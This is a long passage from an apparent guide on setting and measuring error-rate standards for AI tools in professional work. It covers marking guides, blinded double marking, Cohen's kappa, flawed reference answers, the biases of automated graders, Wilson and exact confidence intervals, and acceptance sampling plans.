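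The ability to discipline employees is a fairly weak reason to hold automated work to a stricter standard. Punishing an employee helps clients only if it prevents later errors or leads to compensation, and the human error rate already reflects any preventive effect. A person can usually still be held responsible for automated work, too. Courts, for example, sanction the lawyer who signed the brief. Patients seem to want the same arrangement. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* reports that 71% of survey respondents thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI, and 9% disagreed.

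Holding a professional responsible for errors in automated work can be unfair. A doctor who has two minutes to check a note is responsible for omissions that might take ten minutes to find. A stricter error rate would make this less common, but the right remedy is to give the doctor enough time or make the vendor share the cost.

### More work, and faults the vendor can fix

People tend to produce more work when it becomes cheaper, so the number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls. If lawyers at a firm write 1,000 research memos a year and 2% contain a serious error, the firm produces 20 bad memos. If a tool halves the error rate but makes memos so cheap that the firm produces 5,000, it produces 50 bad ones. To keep the number at 20, the error rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

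Whether the firm should insist on 0.4% depends on how useful the extra 4,000 memos are. Thirty more bad memos may be acceptable if the extra work answers questions that clients previously had to guess at, but if nobody needed it, there is no benefit to offset the errors. The same partners reading five times as many memos also have a fifth of the time for each, so a catch rate from a small trial will probably be too optimistic. The firm should measure it again at the new volume before deciding that the tool meets its limit.

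Asking more of software could also be justified because when a vendor corrects a fault, every customer gets the correction, whereas a profession has to retrain its members one at a time. A repair that costs 100,000 comes to 50 per firm if 2,000 firms use the product. *Truthful AI* also argues that high standards may be less burdensome for AI than for people because others can monitor the system closely and automate much of the checking. This is convincing for bank reconciliations, where software can compare two totals, but less convincing for legal memos, where judging the answer takes nearly as much skill as writing it.

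Central repair has limits. A vendor can introduce a new fault as quickly as it removes an old one, and an update does not correct tax returns that clients have already filed. The buyer can't repair the software itself, but it can reasonably demand that the vendor fix faults quickly and tell customers which past work those faults affected. These commitments protect clients better than a slightly lower error rate at the time of purchase.

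### The case for an equal standard

A client penalized for a miscoded invoice loses the same amount whether a bookkeeper or a tool miscoded it. Rejecting a tool that is better than current practice also harms people, although they are harder to identify. An AI that caught 90 of the 100 emergencies in the Swedish case, with no more unnecessary referrals than the nurse, would fail both the physicians' minimum of 95 and the public's minimum of 100. Without it, the clinic would miss 160 of every 1,000 emergencies instead of 100.

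Supporters of a stricter standard can answer that it encourages vendors to improve, and that the clinic may be able to buy a better tool next year. This is a serious argument because models are improving quickly. But it justifies a delay only if the better tool is likely to arrive soon, because while the clinic waits, it misses 60 more emergencies per 1,000 than it would with the current tool.

Medical researchers often use an equal standard in practice. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compares AI with human second readers. The researchers decided beforehand to call the AI noninferior if it was worse by less than a 5% margin. The AI passed, with a sensitivity of 49.2% against 48.0% for the human readers and a specificity of 96.8% against 96.5%. Some margin is unavoidable because no sample can prove that two rates are identical. But a wide margin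 loosens the standard, so a buyer should set it as carefully as the error limit.

An equal standard also has to specify which people the tool should equal. Suppose five bookkeepers have error rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2% and 4%, and a tool has a rate of 2%, which is their average. Switching to the tool would halve the errors for the last bookkeeper's clients and double them for clients of the first two. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) explains that courts try to hold nearly everyone to the same objective standard, and that the "reasonable person" who sets it is not the average person.

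The standard that professionals want AI to meet can depend on the task. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists, a response rate of only 16%. Of these, 52% wanted a tool that helps dermatologists diagnose to match or beat the best dermatologist. Only 38% wanted the same of a tool for melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers, and many of the others would accept average performance. The lower standard makes sense if patients would otherwise be screened by a nurse or not screened.

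### When a looser standard makes sense

A looser standard is easiest to justify for drafts that reviewers reliably correct, because the client's final version must still meet the usual error limit. This justification does not apply to a tool that posts entries nobody reviews.

A looser standard for finished work is harder to defend, but some researchers are open to it. In the introduction to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, the Swedish researchers write that even modest accuracy can add value by easing workloads and widening access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether a slightly less accurate tool might be worthwhile if it freed radiologists for more complicated scans. They answer "Not necessarily" to the question of whether AI should have lower acceptable error rates in general.

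The case against a stricter standard is clearest for work that people would otherwise not do. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of US public defenders, describes cases where one dashboard video has become twelve streams of footage, more than publicly funded staff can watch. Suppose a defender's office has 1,000 hours of footage and time to watch 200. If useful moments are evenly spread and staff notice 95% of those in the footage they watch, they will find 19% of the total. A tool that finds 70% of the useful moments across all 1,000 hours has six times the staff's miss rate (30% compared with 5%), but finds nearly four times as many moments.

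According to the same study, an early sweep by AI could miss decisive evidence, and checking for this would mean watching the footage after all. A lawyer might also assume that somebody has reviewed the footage the tool passed over. To avoid this, the office can label that footage "not reviewed by a person". It can also spend its 200 hours where a miss would matter most. The justification also no longer holds if the office uses the tool as a reason to cut staff, because those staff would have done some of the tool's work.

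### Average, pattern and responsibility

Arguments about standards often go wrong because people answer a different question from the one at issue. Telling a client that a tool outperforms the average accountant does not address the client's complaint that it misread every one of their leases. Similarly, if a hospital asks how many notes contain a serious error, the fact that a doctor signs each one does not answer the question.

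The best default is to hold automated and human work to the same average error rate, provided the buyer weights errors by severity and counts those that remain after review. The evidence does not show that an error is worse because software made it. A buyer may still set a stricter limit for software because its clients insist on one, but it should recognise this as a commercial decision and estimate how many more errors will occur if the limit rules out a tool that makes fewer errors than people do.

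The pattern of errors needs its own limit, and a stricter standard for software is justified here because one fault can affect so many clients. The bookkeeping firm could require an error rate of no more than 1% overall and no more than 5% for any type of transaction or any client. The process with scattered errors would pass, but the other would fail because it gets every foreign-currency payment wrong. The firm could then exclude those payments from automation or reject the tool.

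Whatever a tool's error rate, the firm has to decide who is responsible for its errors before putting it into use. That includes who reads which outputs, who tells clients about a fault that affected past work, and who pays to correct it. These decisions may matter more for a very accurate tool than for a poor one, because people are less likely to expect its failures.

A stricter average does protect against repeated faults in one situation, when a buyer can't examine every type of work, because a low overall rate at least limits how large an undiscovered problem can be. At a true error rate of 1%, a class of transactions that the tool always gets wrong could contain up to 1,000 of the firm's 100,000 transactions. At 0.1%, it could contain no more than 100, although all of them might belong to the same client.

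## Deciding which outputs count as errors

If one lawyer counts a citation to a repealed statute as an error and a colleague accepts it as background, the same tool could pass or fail depending on which of them reviews its outputs. The buyer therefore needs written rules that two people can apply separately with the same result, and a way to check that their results match.

### Writing the marking guide

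A marking guide defines the unit to be judged, the kinds of error and the severity grades, with examples close to each boundary. For legal answers, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) suggests judging each "consequential" claim, which in a tool for lawyers means any statement that would need authority in a memo or brief. Markers link each claim to its source and choose one of seven labels, such as direct support, partial support, contradiction or unsettled law.

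In the guide's main example, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The tool answers yes, citing the federal rule that sets a 30-day limit. The rule is real and on topic, so a hurried marker might pass the answer, but a neighbouring provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who read the answer on day 40 might give up a valid appeal. The guide calls this "partial support" and puts mistakes about deadlines in the highest risk grade before marking starts.

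A guide also has to define what the question covers. In the fifty-state survey test, the questions didn't specify whether expired provisions count. Michigan's code still contains a benefit formula that applies only to benefit years before October 2000, and the research system STARA lost credit for reporting it. Afane and colleagues classified 44 of STARA's answers as reasoning errors and traced many of them to this ambiguity, which one more sentence in the instructions would have resolved.

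A bookkeeping tool might record a laptop costing 900 as an office expense when the reference ledger treats it as equipment. Whether this is an error depends on the client's threshold for treating purchases as assets, so the marking guide should require markers to apply the client's written policy. The guide also needs rules for refusals and for counting repeated mistakes.

The buyer can test a draft guide by having two people separately mark the same 20 or 30 outputs, then rewriting each rule they applied differently. Those outputs shouldn't count towards the final result, because the buyer has fitted the rules to them. If an unforeseen case turns up later, the buyer adds a rule and re-marks any earlier outputs it affects. For a narrow legal topic, Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 10 to 20 minutes for a first pass at each question, and another 20 to 40 for legal review of the difficult ones.

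### Hiding which output came from the tool

Markers who know that a draft came from the tool may be harsh because they distrust the tool, or lenient because they want the firm to buy it. The buyer can disguise the tool's outputs and shuffle them with staff work, as it did when measuring the human baseline. It shouldn't rewrite the prose, because that could add or remove errors, and it has to keep the citations so that markers can check them. Markers also shouldn't know the tolerable error rate, the running total of errors or each other's marks.

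Markers will still identify some outputs by their style. To find out how many, the buyer can ask markers, after they finish marking, to guess where each output came from. If they guess right 90% of the time, the blinding has failed, and the buyer should give more weight to errors that a marker can prove from a source document than to judgments of quality.

### Using two markers and a third for disputes

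Two people should mark every output in the sample, or at least a random part of it if time is short, and a third should settle their disagreements. According to *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a paper on errors in AI answers to medical questions, low agreement can mean that markers often miss errors, label them incorrectly, or hold different opinions. Markers who miss errors need more time or better access to the sources, while a difference of opinion usually calls for a clearer rule.

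The third person should check the disputed output against the recording rather than cast a deciding vote, because an omission that only one marker noticed is still an omission if the recording confirms it. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, the adjudicator looks for errors in the passage and grades them before reading the comments of the people and the automated grader that flagged it. It also helps to give the adjudicator some outputs on which the markers agreed, without saying which ones they are, because two markers can overlook the same error.

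Some disputes over whether an output is an error have no right answer. Where the law is unsettled, Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend recording the disagreement instead of forcing a consensus. The buyer can calculate the error rate twice, first counting the disputed outputs as errors and then as correct, and see whether the decision changes.

### Cohen's kappa and rare errors

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of outputs on which both markers gave the same verdict. This misleads when errors are rare, because two people who call nearly everything sound will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

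**Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two people mark 200 outputs.

| | Second marker: error | Second marker: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First marker: error | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First marker: sound | 6 | 184 | 190 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The markers agree on 188 outputs, or 94%. But each calls 95% of outputs sound, so random verdicts in those proportions would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. If each marker had flagged half the outputs, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

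The low kappa reflects real disagreement. The two markers flagged 16 outputs between them, but agreed on only four. The error rate is 2% if the buyer counts only the outputs both flagged, and 8% if it counts all 16. The limit is 5%, so the purchase depends on how the third person settles the 12 disputed outputs.

Kappa can also mislead, because a marker who overlooks a third of the errors can have the same kappa as one who flags too much. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example in which two medical tests each agree with a comparison method on 552 of 572 patients, and both have a kappa of 0.78. One test misses 19 of the 59 patients whom the comparison method flags. The other misses only one of 41, but flags 19 whom the comparison method clears. The buyer therefore needs the table of counts as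 well as kappa. Kappa also tends to fall as errors become rarer, even if the markers are just as careful, so it's a poor way to compare batches with very different error rates.

The buyer should calculate agreement between markers separately for each kind of error. Markers will probably agree on whether a cited case exists but disagree more often on whether it supports an inference. A single kappa for all errors would not show which rules need revision.

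### When the reference answer is wrong

The experts who write reference answers make mistakes too, and a tool that gives the right answer where the expert was wrong appears to have made an error. As tools improve, these mistakes cause a larger share of the apparent errors. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, they cause about a quarter of the apparent errors of a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, but about three-quarters of those of a tool that is wrong 1% of the time.

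In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished physics research problems and checked their answers against solutions from the experts who had contributed the problems. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, ended with a score of 49 out of 50, but at first it seemed to have got several more problems wrong. When the researchers consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution matched the agent's answer.

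In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. Most of the grading errors came from simple matching software, which in one case gave no credit for a formula algebraically identical to the reference answer. Similar software could reject a correct bookkeeping entry because the AI tool wrote "Office supplies" and the ledger has "6400 Office Supplies".

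In law, Afane and colleagues rechecked the apparent errors of the AI tool STARA. The tool had reported 181 provisions missing from the US Department of Labor's tables, and 135 of them were real provisions that the Department's attorneys had missed. Many of these were grounds for letting people keep benefits they had received by mistake. A buyer who trusted the tables would have counted all 181 as errors, including the 135 real ones, which were the most valuable thing the tool produced.

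Rechecking only the apparent errors creates its own bias, because it can raise the tool's score but never lower it. Answers that match a wrong reference answer still count as correct, because nobody rechecks them. The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and has warned against it in guidance since 2007. In its example, a new test agrees with an imperfect comparison method on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A reliable third test then settles the nine disagreements, eight of them in the new test's favour, so the new test appears to be right for 219 patients, or 99.5%. But both methods were wrong in seven of the 211 agreements, so the new test's true accuracy is 96.4%. Even settling the disagreements by coin toss would have raised its apparent score. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also reports that experts typically advise against the practice.

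STARA's corrected accuracy of 92% has this weakness because the researchers did not recheck the answers where it and the attorneys agreed. A rough calculation suggests that the effect is small. STARA found 87% of the provisions the attorneys had listed, plus 135 that they had missed. If those 135 were also 87% of what the attorneys missed, then both overlooked about 20 more, which would lower STARA's accuracy by about one percentage point. The number overlooked may be higher, because provisions that the attorneys missed are probably hard to find.

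The form of the answer also affects the size of the bias. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. Chandra and colleagues instead asked for numbers that nobody could easily guess, so an agent and an expert who made unrelated mistakes would hardly ever give the same wrong answer. But some of the physicists had used AI when preparing their solutions, which could lead to shared mistakes even in numerical answers.

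To adjudicate fairly, a buyer can send an expert all the disagreements together with a random sample of the agreements, without revealing which answer came from the tool or which cases are in dispute. The expert decides from the source documents. The buyer then applies each corrected reference answer to every product in the trial and to its own staff's work. If the buyer can recheck only the disagreements, it should report the results of the recheck separately and leave the original score unchanged. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* takes this approach. A third test matched the new product's result in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not reclassify any result, because the third test could also be wrong.

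Reference answers written by a language model are riskier still. *False Confidence* (2026) describes a medical imaging model that scored 0.897 out of 1 against experts' outlines of the bones in 76 neck scans. The same outputs scored 0.973 against outlines drawn by a related model. The two models had learned partly from the same data and shared some mistakes, which counted as correct in the second comparison.

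### What automated graders save, and what they favour

A person who spends ten minutes on each output needs about 333 hours to mark 2,000 of them. An automated grader can mark them in an afternoon and applies the same instructions to every output, but its marks are also affected by features of the outputs that are unrelated to accuracy.

An AI model used to judge outputs may favour its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing which model had written them. All eight favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked that same answer, so the answer's quality can't explain the difference. Naming the model behind each answer weakened the preference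 slightly.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in a blind test where graders scored selections instead of written answers. But graders gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as someone else's, whether or not the labels were true. Graders may therefore be responding both to labels and to a familiar writing style, and a buyer can remove only the labels. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that graders also favour models from the same family and models that behave similarly. A buyer should ask the vendor which model the product runs on and choose a grader from another company.

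Graders also tend to reward length and fluency. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues describe an experiment in which long answers kept their high scores even after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. In another experiment, graders gave higher scores than people did to text that a language model could easily predict, which usually reads smoothly. Detailed instructions help only partly, since graders still favored their own output in a study that used lists of yes-or-no criteria.

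The strength of these biases varies between graders. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that one of four graders showed no preference for longer responses, and warns that a grader's overall agreement with people can hide such differences. A buyer can test for length bias by adding true but useless sentences to some short, correct answers and checking whether the grader's marks change.

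### Correcting the grader's result

Even an unbiased grader makes mistakes, so the share of outputs it flags is not the error rate. The buyer also needs the grader's sensitivity (the share of real errors it flags) and specificity (the share of sound outputs it clears), which it gets by having people mark a subset of the same outputs. The flagged rate combines the errors it catches with its false alarms:

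**Flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

**True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a grader flags 8% of outputs, catches 70% of real errors and clears 96% of sound outputs. The estimated error rate is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.96 − 1), which is 0.04 / 0.66, or about 6.1%. In 1,000 outputs, the grader would flag about 42 real errors and 38 sound outputs, and miss 18 errors.

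This grader would flag 4% of outputs even if none were wrong, so a buyer who relied on the flagged rate and set a limit of 3% would reject a tool that made no errors. The grader also understates the differences between tools. It would flag about 5% of outputs from a tool with a true error rate of 2% and about 17% from a tool with a true rate of 20%, so a tenfold difference in error rates would appear as about a threefold difference in flagged rates.

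*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use it to estimate the share of correct outputs rather than errors, so what they call "sensitivity" is called specificity here. If the flagged rate in this example is below 4%, the formula gives a negative number, which they would report as zero.

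People have to mark some outputs the grader cleared as well as some it flagged, because otherwise the buyer can't learn how many errors the grader misses. The outputs people mark can contain a larger share of errors than the rest. Lee and colleagues show that this difference biases some other correction methods but not this one, provided the grader flags faulty outputs at the same rate in both sets, and likewise sound outputs.

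That condition often fails when the sensitivity and specificity come from somebody else's test. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) used automated graders to estimate the share of wrong labels in a collection of images. Correcting the results with error rates measured on other sets of images gave estimates from 42% to 87%. Correcting them with rates measured against human labels gave 48%. A vendor's figures for its grader therefore can't replace figures measured on the buyer's own subset.

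### Carrying the grader's uncertainty into the result

The corrected rate is only as reliable as the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the grader marked 2,000 outputs and flagged 160. People tested it on 50 known errors, of which it caught 35 (70%), and on 200 sound outputs, of which it cleared 192 (96%). If the buyer treated both percentages as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected rate would run from about 4.3% to 7.9%. The method of Lee and colleagues, which includes the uncertainty in both percentages, gives an interval from about 1% to 10%. If the buyer's limit were 8%, the tool would pass under the first interval, but the buyer could not tell from the second whether it met the limit.

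Most of the interval's extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. The estimated error rate would be 7.5% if the specificity were 97% but 1.6% if it were 93%, and a result of 192 out of 200 is compatible with both. Narrowing the interval substantially requires more human marking, because grading even an unlimited number of outputs would narrow it by less than a tenth.

### When graders save human work

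If people have to mark outputs anyway, the buyer could skip the grader and calculate the error rate from their marks. In the example, this would have given a narrower interval. People would have to mark about 825 outputs to find 50 real errors at a rate of about 6%, and those marks alone would give an interval from about 4.4% to 7.7%. Using all 825 to correct the grader's results on the 2,000 outputs would give an interval from about 3% to 9%.

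Lee and colleagues work out when a grader reduces the number of human marks needed for a given precision. By their formula, if half of all outputs are wrong, a grader has to judge correctly more than 85% of the right outputs and more than 85% of the wrong ones. If 6% are wrong, both thresholds rise to 95%. Graders are therefore least useful for measuring good tools, which are the ones a buyer is most likely to be considering. The researchers tested seven graders on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none met the condition, though the strongest came close. On an easier benchmark, even a small model met it.

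*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on multiple-choice questions. Eight models graded one another, making 56 pairs of grader and graded model. The grader reduced the human marking needed in only six pairs on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. The best pair needed about 30% fewer human marks. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have required four times as many human marks as doing without it. When most answers are correct, a grader can look accurate by accepting almost all of them. These figures leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the grader's sensitivity, so the real reduction in human marking would be smaller.

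The price of running the grader matters less. In the six favourable pairs, the grader saved money once a human mark cost more than a threshold that ranged from 9 cents to about $22, depending on the pair. Ten minutes of a lawyer's or doctor's time usually costs more than that.

A grader can still help find errors, even if people's marks determine the error rate. It can search thousands of outputs for likely mistakes, which experts then check, and the confirmed cases may reveal a type of work that the tool always gets wrong. A buyer that tests the same tool repeatedly can also spread the cost of human marking by reusing the marked subset for several rounds, until the vendor changes the product or the grader.

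## Drawing a sample and calculating the error rate

Once the markers agree on what counts as an error, the buyer has to choose which outputs they will mark. If they find errors in 4 of 200 research memos, the error rate in that sample is 2%, but in another 200 memos from the same files they might find errors in one memo or in eight. The buyer needs to draw a sample that resembles the rest of its work and calculate how far the true rate could be from 2%.

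### Drawing from the buyer's own work

The population is all the work the error rate should apply to, such as every visit note that three clinics will produce next year. Since that work doesn't exist yet, the buyer samples recent work. The sample should cover a period long enough to include busy and unusual months. A bookkeeping firm that samples only June, for example, will miss the year-end adjustments.

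The buyer lists and numbers every item from the period, uses a spreadsheet to pick numbers at random, and runs the tool on the corresponding items. The first 200 items of the month are not a random sample, and neither are 200 that a manager considers typical, since the manager may well leave out the messy ones.

Every item drawn has to stay in the sample, even if it is hard to judge. If markers find 4 errors in a sample of 200 outputs but can't judge 10 others because the recordings are missing, the sample's error rate is between 2% (4 of 200) and 7% (14 of 200). Replacing those 10 with items that are easier to check would hide this uncertainty.

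The precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of items checked. Their share of the total matters only when it is large, so a firm with 200,000 transactions needs barely more checks than a firm with 20,000 for the same precision.

### Why chosen cases mislead

Vendors often offer to demonstrate a tool on cases they have picked, and many pilots rely on staff who volunteer. Either approach can give the wrong error rate. If 80% of a firm's memos are simple and 20% are difficult, and the tool makes errors in 1% of the simple ones and 11% of the difficult ones, its overall error rate is 3%. But if volunteers mostly try the tool on simple memos, and only 5% of theirs are difficult, they will find errors in about 1.5%. Collecting more memos from the same volunteers would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate at about 1.5%.

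Sceptical staff cause the opposite problem by looking for questions the tool will get wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that practitioners often test AI on 10 to 50 cases and choose each one based on earlier results. Such a search is useful because it can prove that the tool fails on some type of work. If it finds nothing, the tool may be sound or the searchers may have looked in the wrong places. A buyer can run this kind of search as well as measure the error rate on a sample, as long as it leaves the hand-picked cases out of the calculation.

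### From a count of errors to an interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that, over many random samples, captures the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook formula used earlier for benchmark scores, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of the sample rate *p*, where *n* is the number of units sampled. It works well enough for a score of 80%, but poorly for low error rates. If a sample contains no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the tool's true error rate is exactly zero.

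*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulated tests of the textbook formula, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 items, the formula's 95% intervals captured the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over good and bad models. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) reports that the formula does worse for very accurate tools. With fewer than 50 items, the intervals often captured the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less.

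The Wilson interval is a better choice and needs only a calculator. For *x* errors in *n* units, its two ends are:

**(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)**

The extra numbers are roughly equivalent to adding four imaginary outputs to the sample, two wrong and two right. For 4 errors in 200 units, the square root is √(3.92 + 0.96), or 2.21, and the interval is (5.92 ± 4.33) / 203.84, which runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The textbook formula would have given 0.1% to 3.9%. A buyer with a limit of 4% would have accepted the tool based on the textbook interval, but would have hesitated after seeing that the Wilson interval extends to 5.0%.

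The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, is calculated directly from binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the true error rate at which a sample would contain four errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a sample would contain four or more only 2.5% of the time. Here it runs from 0.5% to 5.0%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. Anglin considers both reasonable and found that the exact interval always had at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate. The Wilson interval is fine for a general estimate, but the exact interval is safer if a purchase or a penalty depends on the error rate staying under a limit.

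A buyer that only wants to know whether the error rate is below a limit can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% risk at the upper end. The acceptance tests below use exact one-sided bounds. If an automated grader did the marking, the buyer needs Lee and colleagues' wider interval instead.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many units. Only units in the denominator count, so measuring recall takes a large sample when the items the tool should find are rare. According to Anglin's table, a buyer who expects a recall of 90% and wants to know it to within five points needs about 145 items that the tool should have found. If 2% of invoices are duplicates, a random sample would need about 7,250 invoices to contain that many duplicates.

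### When the sample contains no errors

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent units is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a one-sided upper bound of about 3/*n*. After 100 notes with no errors, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. They credited the formula to Hanley and advised using it for samples of more than 30. Researchers still use it to plan studies. The protocol for *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* notes that if none of 1,250 patients given methoxyflurane, a painkiller, had a liver problem, researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per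 1,000.

Buyers can use the rule to quickly check a vendor's success story. If a pilot of 40 contracts produced no invented clauses, the system could still invent clauses in up to about 7% of contracts. The bound is nearly useless for very small samples. With no errors in 15 items, it is 18%, and the statistical software described in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives no results for fewer than 15 items.

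### An acceptance test

Before an acceptance test, the buyer fixes how many units to check and how many errors to allow. To show at 95% confidence that an error rate is below 2%, the buyer needs a test that a tool with a rate of exactly 2% would pass no more than 5% of the time. Such a tool would process 149 units without an error 4.9% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹), so the buyer can check 149 units and allow no errors. The buyer can allow one error if it checks 236 units. The same calculation gives these sample sizes for other limits.

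| Limit on the error rate | No errors allowed | One error allowed | Two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 units | 93 units | 124 units |
| 2% | 149 units | 236 units | 313 units |
| 1% | 299 units | 473 units | 628 units |

The buyer has to choose one column before it starts checking. Suppose it instead checks 149 units, extends the sample to 236 if it finds one error, and accepts the tool if it finds no more. A tool with a true error rate of 2% would have a 4.9% chance of passing at 149 units and a further 2.6% chance of passing at 236, so the risk of accepting it would be 7.5% instead of 5%.

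The test with no errors allowed needs only a small sample, but it often rejects good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, gets through 149 units without an error only 22% of the time (0.99¹⁴⁹). Even a tool with a rate of 0.5% fails more often than it passes. A buyer who tested five products this way might reject all of them, including several well within the limit, and conclude that the technology was not ready.

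### Protecting the buyer on both sides

In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, Truett (2013) found the same fault in US military testing. Testers commonly set one required failure rate and demanded strong evidence that a system was better. If the limit was 10% and the test allowed one failure in 50 trials, a system that failed only 5% of the time would have a 27.9% chance of passing.

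Truett's remedy is to set two error rates, one that should pass and one that should fail, and a tolerable risk of getting each wrong. Quality engineers call the chance of rejecting a good product the producer's risk and the chance of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk. The names are a little misleading here, because a firm that rejects a good tool also loses the savings it would have brought. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on industrial inspection, the customary values are 5% for the producer's risk and 10% for the consumer's.

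A tool with an error rate of 2% has about a 5% chance of passing each of the following tests. The tests differ in how likely a tool with a lower error rate is to pass.

| Units checked | Errors allowed | Chance that a 1% tool passes | Chance that a 0.5% tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 47% |
| 236 | 1 | 32% | 67% |
| 386 | 3 | 46% | 87% |
| 969 | 12 | 82% | Over 99% |

A sample of 386 units is enough if the buyer expects candidate tools to have error rates near 0.5%. If the buyer wants a tool with a 1% error rate to have a fair chance of passing, it needs nearly a thousand units, because distinguishing 1% from 2% is much harder than distinguishing 0.5% from 2%.

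Many buyers can't afford a thousand checks, so they have to decide whether accepting a bad system or rejecting a good one would be worse. In one of Truett's examples, a system with a 10% failure rate should pass, one with a 20% rate should fail, and the budget covers 50 trials. Allowing up to six failures accepts the bad system 10% of the time and rejects the good one 23% of the time. Allowing up to seven raises the first risk to 19% and lowers the second to 12%. Most buyers would choose the stricter rule for serious clinical errors, but the looser one may be better for miscoded stationery, since staff can correct the occasional mistake cheaply.

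### Testing in stages

The buyer can stop checking as soon as the tool has failed. In the 969-unit test, that happens at the thirteenth error, regardless of the results for the remaining units. A tool with an error rate of 5% would reach its thirteenth error after about 260 units on average, so stopping there would save more than 700 checks. Stopping early doesn't change either risk, provided the buyer checks the units in random order.

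Stopping early to accept a tool needs more planning. *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares two tests for a batch of 1,000 items. In the single-stage test, the inspector checks 134 items and accepts the batch if at most three are defective. In the two-stage test, the inspector checks 88 items, accepts the batch if at most one is defective and rejects it if four or more are. With two or three defects, the inspector checks another 88 items and accepts the batch if the total number of defects is four or fewer. Both tests accept a batch with 5% defects about 8% of the time. The two-stage test accepts a batch with 1% defects slightly more often (98% against 97%) and needs only about 106 checks on average to do so.

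Small buyers can take a sampling plan from a published table. One plan in the US Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) gives 90% confidence of rejecting batches with 10% or more defects. For a batch of 401 to 10,000 items, the inspector checks 34 and accepts the batch if there are no defects or rejects it if there are four or more. If there are one to three, the inspector checks 34 more and accepts the batch if the total across both samples is at most three. The plan is quick, but a batch with 5% defects passes only about 57% of the time.

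The buyer must not recalculate an ordinary test after every few outputs and stop when the result looks good. Zhou and colleagues' *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns that this raises the chance of a false result above the stated level, and that with unlimited checking a false result eventually becomes certain.

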